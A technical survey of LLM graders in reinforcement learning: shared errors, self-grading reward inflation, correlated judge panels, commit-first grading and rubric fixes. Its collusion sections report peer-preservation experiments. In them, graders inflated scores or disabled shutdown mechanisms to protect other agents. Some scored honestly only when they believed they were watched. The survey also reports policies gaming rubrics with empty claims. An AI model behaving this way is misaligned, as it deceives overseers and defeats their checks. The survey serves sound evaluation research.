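*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) gives an example. The task was to write a Python function that merges intervals if they overlap or touch. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote code that also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do neither. The grader, Claude Opus 4.8, found the responsible line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. When Opus attempted the task, it failed two times out of three, with variants of the same misconception.

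A shared error can reverse the training reward on particular questions. Suppose a grader accepts only answers that match its own, and its own answers are wrong on 20% of questions. It grades the other 80% perfectly, but on the 20% it rejects every right answer and accepts its own wrong one. Its average discrimination can be well above zero while training makes the policy worse on that 20%. The problem is especially serious for a policy that has become more accurate than its grader, because its right answers earn no reward on questions the grader gets wrong.

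The harm from shared errors depends on how often the wrong answers coincide. Gupta and Joshi describe *TTRL* (2025), which uses the policy's most common answer as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because the policy's wrong answers varied and rarely matched a wrong key. Rewards can become less accurate as training makes the answers more alike. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

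### How often models make the same mistake

Different models' wrong answers coincide much more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

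Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong option that would also mislead many readers, but the cause makes little difference for grading.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. This overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models were underrated, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

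A grader that only reads and judges an answer shows a similar bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine graders in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after adjusting for those models' accuracy. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

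Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shared errors in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by having models check solutions on nine benchmarks. They defined the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the checker came from another model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. Checking helped more on Sudoku and mathematics than on factual questions, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. Many rubric-graded tasks, such as medical advice, depend heavily on facts.

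A grader can favor its own wrong answers even when it isn't told who wrote them. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small vision models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the grader had produced it. Familiar wording may explain part of this, but many of the answers probably passed because the grader misread the image the same way both times.

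### Training on the model's own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model trained on its own verdicts became much better at passing its own grading but no better at the task. Qwen3-4B was both policy and grader, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without an answer key. Direct preference optimization then made accepted answers more probable than rejected ones. The reference judge was a program that compared final answers with the key on 1,319 test questions.

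The grader's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy was still flat.

Qwen3-4B can normally solve most of these problems. Zhou kept its accuracy low by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short structured reply, so that the policy would make plenty of mistakes for the grader to accept. The accepted wrong answers were tidy but had arithmetic errors, and they became shorter on average during training. The policy was therefore not gaining credit by padding its answers, unlike the medical policies in earlier experiments, which seem to have done so.

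A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then moved by less than 0.01, so the inflation came from the grader's verdicts, not the training method. This finding is firmer than the claim that the grader's verdicts could not have taught the policy anything. The flat accuracy under self-grading is weak evidence for that claim, because even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only 0.03 in the control's two short rounds.

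### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

The size of the inflation follows from three numbers. Let a be the policy's accuracy, with f and m as before (the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates). The pass rate counts the right answers that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that it accepts:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy a leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am

In the first of the three runs, accuracy after training was about 0.20. The grader accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and 96.5% of right ones, so m is 0.035. The gap is 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

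Before training, the policy had an accuracy of 0.209 and the grader passed 65.1% of its wrong answers, so the same calculation gives a gap of 0.51. Most of the final gap therefore existed before training, which added a little over 0.2.

Since f is at most 1 and m is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. The table compares this ceiling, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

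| Qwen3 policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, a variant of the maths problems, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

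The ceiling follows from arithmetic as long as accuracy doesn't fall during training, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close training came to the ceiling when the policy made many mistakes. With reasoning allowed, the grader still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers.

### Whether other graders notice

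If the policy had only learned the quirks of its own grader, an unrelated grader should have caught the mistakes. Zhou had four other models regrade the answers from the first run, and also tried a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B that accepted an answer only if all three did.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Discrimination, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
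| Qwen3-4B (the training grader) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.311 → 0.086 |

Every grader accepted more wrong answers after training, including models that weren't used in the training. The effect was weakest for Llama. About half of the drop in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from rejecting more right answers rather than accepting more wrong ones.

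The panel still passed 55% of wrong answers, and 65% on average over three runs. Shared errors account for only about eight points of the 55%, because three independent graders with these individual rates would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The overlap was much larger on programming problems, where three graders all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times what independence would predict, even though no training had taken place.

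Using other graders for the training reward did not solve the problem either. When Llama graded a Qwen policy, the final gap was 0.40, compared with 0.61 under self-grading on the same 128 test questions, although Llama was the stricter grader from the start. When the whole panel graded, the share of wrong answers that all three graders accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

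Zhou then repeated the self-grading experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and grader, in five runs with different random seeds. In three runs the pass rate rose from 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two it ended at 0.60 and 0.64, and the grader did not become more lenient towards wrong answers. A single run without inflation is therefore poor evidence that a self-grading setup is safe. Qwen3-4B also graded the Gemma answers from three of the runs. In the two with inflation, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% before training to 62% and 64% after. In the one without, it accepted slightly fewer wrong answers after training.

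### Making the grader answer first

In all these cases the grader read the policy's answer and judged whether it looked right. Telling the grader to solve the problem itself and to reject when in doubt helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the grader could see the policy's answer throughout. On this test's 128 questions, 1.2% is about one answer, but hiding the policy's answer entirely gave the same rate on all 1,319 questions.

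A simple bound explains why this works. Under the new rule the grader can accept a wrong answer only if its own answer is the same wrong one, so

false-positive rate = (chance that the grader is wrong) × (chance that its wrong answer is the same one)

Both chances refer to the problems that the policy got wrong. The second is at most 1, so the false-positive rate cannot exceed the grader's own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it acted as the grader, so the false-positive rate should be at most 7%. The observed rate was 71.9%, so under the earlier instruction the grader cannot have been working out its answers independently of the one it was shown.

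Part of the improvement may come from letting the grader reason at greater length. The ordinary grader could write at most 256 tokens. In the runs with a Gemma policy, the grader that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens and had its reasoning mode on.

When Zhou used this stricter grading as the training reward, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. However, the policy's accuracy at mathematics did not improve.

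The policy and grader had the same weights, but the policy solved 20% of the problems under its restrictions and the grader solved 93% without them, so the grader was not weak. The experiment shows that a grader much better than the policy at solving the problems can stop rewarding wrong answers once it has to use that ability.

### When the grader cannot solve the task

The bound gives little protection if the grader is usually wrong. Zhou tested this on programming problems by generating 16 programs for each problem and selecting the one a grader rated highest. With Qwen3-8B as the grader, having it commit to its own solution first cut the gap between the selected programs' pass rate and their true success rate from 0.378 to 0.227. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

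Gozel found the same split with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run over 12 rounds, and each round's best-scoring programs seeded the next. Visible tests determined half of each program's score, and Claude Opus 4.8's grade determined the other half. Hidden tests served as the reference judge. The table counts the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs of each task.

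| Task | Ordinary grading | Grader commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the duration task, Opus committed to a solution that accepted malformed input and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the search reproduced the grader's mistake, and its final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden tests while their scores averaged 0.99.

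Before relying on this method, a developer can have the grader attempt some of the tasks and check its answers, which cost Gozel pennies. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the bad result there. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. Because the grader commits to one solution at the start of each run, its perfect result on that task may be partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and under ordinary grading it accepted only 4 bad programs out of 96, so a grader's size was a poor guide to whether it shared the error. These are two small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders, but others can check the counts against the published records.

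The medical-image results are the clearest warning. Jin and colleagues had each model answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, and in 79% of cases the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. The results probably differ from those of the maths experiment because these models had no unused ability to draw on, so a second attempt ran into the same difficulty as the first.

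### How much a panel adds

Combining several graders' verdicts cancels individual mistakes if the mistakes are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

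Kohli's measure of independence is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so adding more judges with this correlation would never bring the total above about 2.6 votes.

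The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. On a different task, picking the better of two answers, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

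The reference is debatable because people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, and several models that side with the minority may be reading the sentences reasonably. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The best single judge is also hard to identify without an answer key.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

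*CARE* estimates the influences that judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and separates them from quality. Gupta and Joshi report that it beats majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it as a training reward.

These results are also relevant to reference judges. Three judges with the correlation that Kohli measured would count as about 1.7 independent votes. That figure is only an illustration for the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, because their panel contained different models.

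### From exact answers to rubrics

Zhou's training experiments used no rubrics. They suppressed the policy's reasoning, trained the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers instead of with GRPO, and used maths problems that each had one exact answer. Several conditions would have to hold for the inflation to appear in rubric grading too.

The policy would need to fail many of the criteria, which it often does. The formula for the gap still applies if a is the share of the rubric's weight that an answer deserves and f and m are weighted in the same way. According to their panel, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini deserved about 36% of the points at the end of training, so its training reward could in principle have been up to 0.64 too high.

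The grader would also have to judge by plausibility instead of comparing the answer with something definite. That is less likely with constitutive criteria, which state what the answer must contain. Specific criteria written by physicians may be one reason a self-graded policy could improve on HealthBench when graded by GPT-4.1. *VeriHarness* (2026) makes the related point that models can catch their own mistakes when the check is narrower than the original task or brings in outside evidence.

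Even a specific criterion works only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave graders wrong answers in place of the correct references and told them to grade by those answers. The graders often failed to do this when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. A rubric that corrects a shared error creates the same kind of conflict, though graders may follow a true correction more readily than a wrong reference.

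*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found direct evidence that rubric graders make the same mistakes. It examined 92 errors that one grader had made on HealthBench criteria. Three language models judging the same cases repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. The study did not train a policy, so it doesn't show whether training would make such errors more common.

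The remedy of having the grader answer first transfers to open-ended questions less easily than the problem does. Correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number, but good answers to a medical question can differ in almost every sentence. If the grader commits only to a yes-or-no verdict on a claim, any two wrong verdicts are the same, so the bound loses the protection it gets when wrong answers differ. If the grader writes a full answer and uses that as the standard, it may mark down good answers that take another approach. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found this kind of harm even with high-quality references. When the task was to find errors in summaries, which can be worded in many ways, a reference summary led the grader to flag correct sentences. Where a question had one acceptable answer, a reference raised the grader's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy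 on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919.

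## Collusion between policy and grader

A grader colludes with the policy if it could tell that an answer is bad but passes it anyway, either because of who wrote it or because of a convention between the two, such as a stock phrase that marks answers to let through. This differs from a shared mistake, where the grader passes a bad answer because it doesn't see the fault. Training could produce such a convention by accident if the policy gets more reward for writing the phrase and the grader gets more reward for passing answers that contain it.

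Developers sometimes use "collusion" more loosely. In its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that a Claude grader could collude "intentionally or accidentally" by judging a model more favourably when it recognises the model as itself or a similar Claude model. Such accidental favouritism falls outside the narrower definition if the grader can't tell that the answer is bad.

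### Three test cases

Suppose the policy and the grader are copies of a model that wrongly treats a certain drug as safe in pregnancy. The policy recommends the drug, and the grader marks the criterion "gives only safe advice" as met. This is not collusion, because the grader would pass the same advice from any source.

In another case, a policy and a grader train together, and over thousands of updates the grader goes from crediting 15% of unmet criteria to crediting 40%. If it is equally lenient with all answers, it isn't colluding, even if its activations still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Xie and colleagues, for example, got far better verdicts from a 1.7B grader's activations than from its written output. The drift becomes collusion only if the leniency starts to depend on who wrote the answer, or on some mark the policy has learned to include.

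Collusion is clear when a grader detects that a safety warning is missing, identifies the answer as written by a copy of itself, and for that reason marks the warning as present.

The training reward could look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

| Change to the experiment | Shared false belief | General leniency | Collusion with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the same answer to an unrelated model | Still passes | Still passes | Fails, if the grader relies on the label |
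| Have an unrelated model write an answer with the same fault | Still passes | Still passes | Fails |
| Reward the grader for accurate verdicts | Little change until it learns the missing fact | Becomes stricter with everyone | Becomes stricter with copies, at least where it expects a check |
| Regrade with the grader's version from before joint training | Still passes | Fails | Fails, if the collusion arose during training |

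Relabelling is the easiest of these tests to run, but it can miss favouritism or suggest it where there is none. A grader that recognises a copy from its writing may ignore a false label. If a grader is more lenient with an answer labelled as a famous model's, it may be inferring that a strong model makes fewer mistakes, which is reasonable and not favouritism.

### What collusion requires

The grader has to recognise its partner, have some reason to favour it, and have a way to do so through its verdicts.

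Recognition is the easiest condition to meet in self-grading. If the grader only ever sees the policy's answers, it doesn't need to be able to identify its own text, which models are poor at doing.

A frozen grader gains nothing from the policy's success, so any reason to collude would have to come from its earlier training, for example a general disposition to protect other models. If the grader is still being trained, its own reward can give it a reason to collude.

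The third condition is not trivial, because an equal bonus for every answer cancels out in GRPO, so a grader can't make training go better for the policy by being generous to all of its answers. It can instead favour answers that contain an agreed marker, which training then makes more common. Or it can give every answer the maximum score, which removes the training signal and leaves the policy unchanged. If a grader were disposed to protect a copy of itself from being changed, giving every answer the maximum score would be an effective way to do it.

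### When leniency pays

Suppose one network writes an answer y and then a verdict v, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and v is the reward. The change in the network's weights that raises the expected reward fastest is

E[v × ∇log π(y)] + E[v × ∇log π(v given y)]

Here π is the probability that the network assigns to a piece of text, ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability, and E is an average over many samples. The term before the plus sign makes answers that passed more probable, and the term after it makes passing verdicts more probable, whether the answer is good or bad.

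If training adjusts only the answer tokens, as in basic GRPO, it uses only the part before the plus sign. Any drift in the verdicts is then a side effect of the shared weights and has no built-in direction.

The incentive changes if the verdict tokens are trained on the same reward. Suppose the network grades one bad answer four times and passes it once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the mistaken verdict an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58, which makes the grader more likely to pass that answer.

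Outside checks can reverse this. Let a passing verdict earn λ, and let a verdict that an outside check confirms earn μ. If checks fall at random on a share c of the verdicts, then on a bad answer

- passing earns λ
- failing earns c × μ on average

The grader earns more reward by being lenient whenever λ is greater than c × μ. If the developer checks one verdict in ten, the reward for accuracy has to be more than ten times the reward for a pass to remove the incentive to be lenient. This calculation assumes that the grader can't predict which verdicts the developer will check. If it can, it earns the most reward by being accurate on those and lenient on the rest.

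The simplest solution is to set λ to zero. The grader then gets no reward for the policy's success and learns only from an outside standard, such as the GPT-4.1 verdicts that Ye and colleagues used or Moonshot's exact checks.

### Training the rubric writer

A model that writes its own rubric has a similar incentive to make it easy to satisfy, as with the self-rubric reward in *Think-with-Rubrics*. Two other systems avoid this by basing the rubric writer's reward on something other than the policy's score.

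In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), Sheng, Ma and colleagues trained one network both to solve maths problems and to write criteria for grading the reasoning. A separate frozen model applied the criteria. A criterion counted as valid if, across several attempts at the same question, some attempts met it and others didn't, and meeting it had a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. The network's reward for writing criteria was the share that were valid, so it got no reward for a criterion that every attempt met.

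The way the rewards combine gives further protection, because rubric credit cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the rubric adds between 0 and 1, so a wrong answer totals at most 0 and a right one at least 1.

The validity test can pass a criterion by chance. If four of eight attempts are right, a criterion that four attempts meet for reasons unrelated to correctness would still pass about 24% of the time. The larger limitation is that the method needs an answer key, which most rubric-graded tasks lack.

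Li and colleagues did without a key in *EVOLM*. Their rubric writer's reward is

0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is correct)

A rubric that gives both answers full marks has a margin of zero, so leniency isn't rewarded here either. But a convention shared by the policy and the rubric writer might be. The policy writes both answers in each pair, and in some pairs it sees a rubric when writing the preferred answer but not the rejected one. If the rubric writer often required some arbitrary feature, such as a particular closing phrase, the preferred answers would tend to have it and the rejected ones would not. Rubrics requiring the phrase would then produce a wide margin, and the policy would learn to write it. In other pairs the preferred answer is just the more recent one, so the rubric writer could also be rewarded for favoring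 whatever habit the policy was already picking up.

Collusion between policy and grader is a possible weakness in the design, but there is no sign that it caused much trouble. The policy improved on benchmarks where a program checks the answers, and a convention that only raised the grader's scores would not produce that improvement. On writing tasks, however, nothing outside the system would correct such a convention.

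| What training rewards | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|
| The answers only | Not directly, though verdicts can drift |
| Verdicts, for the policy's score | Yes |
| Verdicts, for matching outside labels | No, unless the labels are lenient |
| Rubrics, for the policy's score on them | Yes |
| Rubrics, for separating newer or rubric-guided answers from others | No, but an arbitrary convention could |
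| Rubrics, for agreeing with an answer key | No |

### Do models go easier on copies and peers?

A grader may already be inclined to favour the policy it grades, and Anthropic has tested its own models for this bias. For the April card, Anthropic had Claude models score records of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or escalating the agent's own permissions. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another frontier model. A small Claude-family model that was not one of the graders had actually written all the records, so only the label could make a difference.

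Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar test and calls the concern a "collusion risk".

| Grader | Extra leniency when told that Claude was the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in 3 of 4 versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points out of 10 |
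| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, a clear effect |

Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, but the effect is hardly larger than the April result that counted as null. Either effect would rarely decide a verdict. Labels mattered more in some other experiments. Chae and colleagues found a difference of about 0.4 on a seven-point scale. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that swapping the labels on pairs of news summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of its datasets.

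*The Quiet Bundling* found that, in code review, neither Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 rated its own company's code more favourably. This test is closer to ordinary grading than Anthropic's records of misconduct are, and its result deserves as much weight as the positive ones.

A stronger effect appears when a model judges something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different positions in a conversation. In a fresh conversation, a model's ratings separated working code patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 (the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one). When the model rated a patch in the same turn as writing it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had just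 written. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

These models could evidently tell that the actions were bad, which makes this a borderline case of collusion. But telling a model that it was the author did not by itself produce the bias, so the cause seems to be where the action appears in the conversation more than loyalty to a copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues also think the bias is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion. The effect should be small for most rubric graders, because they receive the answer in a fresh prompt. A policy that writes an answer and grades it in the same conversation would be more susceptible to the bias.

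### Graders that protect a peer from shutdown

The closest thing to the clear case of collusion comes from experiments in which a low score has consequences for the model being graded. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models office tasks involving another AI agent they had supposedly worked with before. In one task, the model scored 20 of the agent's outputs against a benchmark, knowing that a score below a threshold would lead to the agent's shutdown. The researchers had designed the outputs to fail. Nobody told the models to protect the agent, yet all eight sometimes did, by inflating scores or by other means such as disabling the shutdown mechanism. The highest rate for any such behaviour was 99%, towards agents with a cooperative record.

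According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some graders scored accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. This is good evidence that they could tell the work was bad. It also makes predictable checks a poor safeguard.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across four models, the graders protected the human about as much as the AI, so the behaviour looks like a general reluctance to harm a colleague rather than a special loyalty among AI systems. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to show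 this behaviour more, which matters if developers choose small models as graders.

A rubric grader in training normally sees a question, an answer and a criterion. It has no history with the policy, and its prompt does not say that a low score will shut anything down. The experiments show that models can grade dishonestly for a reason of their own, but the ordinary grading prompt does not give them that reason.

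### Evidence from rubric training

No published study has reported collusion between policy and grader in rubric-graded training. The reported failures have simpler explanations, such as general leniency, exploitable errors and shared mistakes.

In Zhou's self-grading experiment, the one that most resembles collusion, the grader came to accept more of the policy's wrong answers. Unrelated graders did too, whereas a private convention between the policy and the training grader would have worked only on that grader.

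A policy and its grader could develop a private convention. When Kim and Choi gave their graders animal preferences, the policy acquired them. This shows that copies of a model can influence each other through text that would look ordinary to a human reader, though the preferences had nothing to do with passing bad work.

None of the leniency tests examined a policy and grader that were still training together, which is when a convention between them would form. Relabelling the answers would probably not reveal a convention anyway, because the grader would be responding to something in the answer, not the name attached to it.

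## Ways to compensate for a weak or related grader

A developer who can't get a better or less closely related grader can still make the existing one more reliable. In some experiments, it has helped to harden the grader against known tricks, have it produce its own answer before grading, add other graders to form a panel, or run an occasional exact check. Other remedies change the rest of the training setup, including which criteria count at a given step, what evidence a verdict requires, how the rubric's points are added up, and whether training uses a grader at all.

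### Varying the criteria during training

A criterion that counts toward the reward at every training step is a fixed target, so the policy benefits from learning tricks such as opening with a tidy summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. An answer's reward is the share of the remaining criteria's total weight that it earns. The grader uses the same reduced rubric for all answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable.

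If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f. This makes little difference, because GRPO rescales the scores anyway. Dropout mainly adds noise:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²dₖ²

In this formula, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and dₖ is the answer's verdict on that criterion (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. Suppose one answer leads another by 6 points, either from one criterion worth 6 points or from six criteria worth 1 point each. When f is one half, the average lead is 3 points in both cases. But the single criterion gives a lead of 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, whereas the six small ones give a lead of 2 to 4 points about 78% of the time. The training signal is therefore noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as a proven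 mechanism. The noise also affects deserved leads as much as undeserved ones.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, scored the policies' answers to separate test prompts. Without dropout, the reference score of the 8B medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table gives averages for the 8B policies over steps 400 to 600. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's, in percentage points.

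| Criteria dropped | Medical reference score | Medical gap | Science reference score | Science gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were closer together, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, so a developer who has a reference judge and stops at the peak would gain much less from dropout than one who trains to step 600.

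Every setting had only one run except the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped, whose two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so whether dropout appears to help depends on which run one picks. Given this variation between runs, the medical gains in the table are too small to rely on. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at both dropout rates.

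Rubrics often reward one requirement several times. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent at only one step in eight. A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, again mostly in single runs.

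The basic method adds almost no overhead because it needs no extra grading calls. However, it cannot remove an error that affects most criteria. If a grader favors long answers on every criterion, they will score higher no matter which criteria remain.

### Requiring evidence for each verdict

A policy can also earn credit just by claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a Qwen2.5 policy trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and told to maximise its score. When asked to derive the Boltzmann distribution under a constraint, the policy didn't give the derivation. It got full marks for an answer stating that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria.

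After 600 steps, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, but told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. A further check withdrew credit if the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for the content.

| Stage of grading | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
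|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| After regrading with the new instructions | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

Almost all of the correction came from the new instructions, so the grader could recognise most empty claims once it was told to look for them. Because the warning and the demand for quotations were in the same prompt, we can't tell which mattered more. In 41.2% of groups, the original grading had given full marks to all eight answers to a prompt, so the rubric reward was the same for every answer.

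Without an instruction to maximise its score, the larger model learned a different trick, which was to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote the instruction "provide a quantitative example" without giving one, and still earned 30 points out of 30. Regrading answers from late in training lowered their mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

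Requiring the grader to quote evidence would not prevent all undeserved credit. A careless grader can quote a sentence that meets one part of a compound criterion and pass the whole criterion. The quoted sentence may also be false. Wang and colleagues used regrading only to measure the problem, so their experiment doesn't show what a policy would learn if it were trained on rewards from this stricter grading. Grading would also take more compute, because the grader would have to write out evidence instead of just answering true or false.

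### Grouping criteria

Even when the grader's verdicts are accurate, a rubric can let easy points make up for a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this problem with Qwen3 policies. The training grader was Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, and the main reference judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

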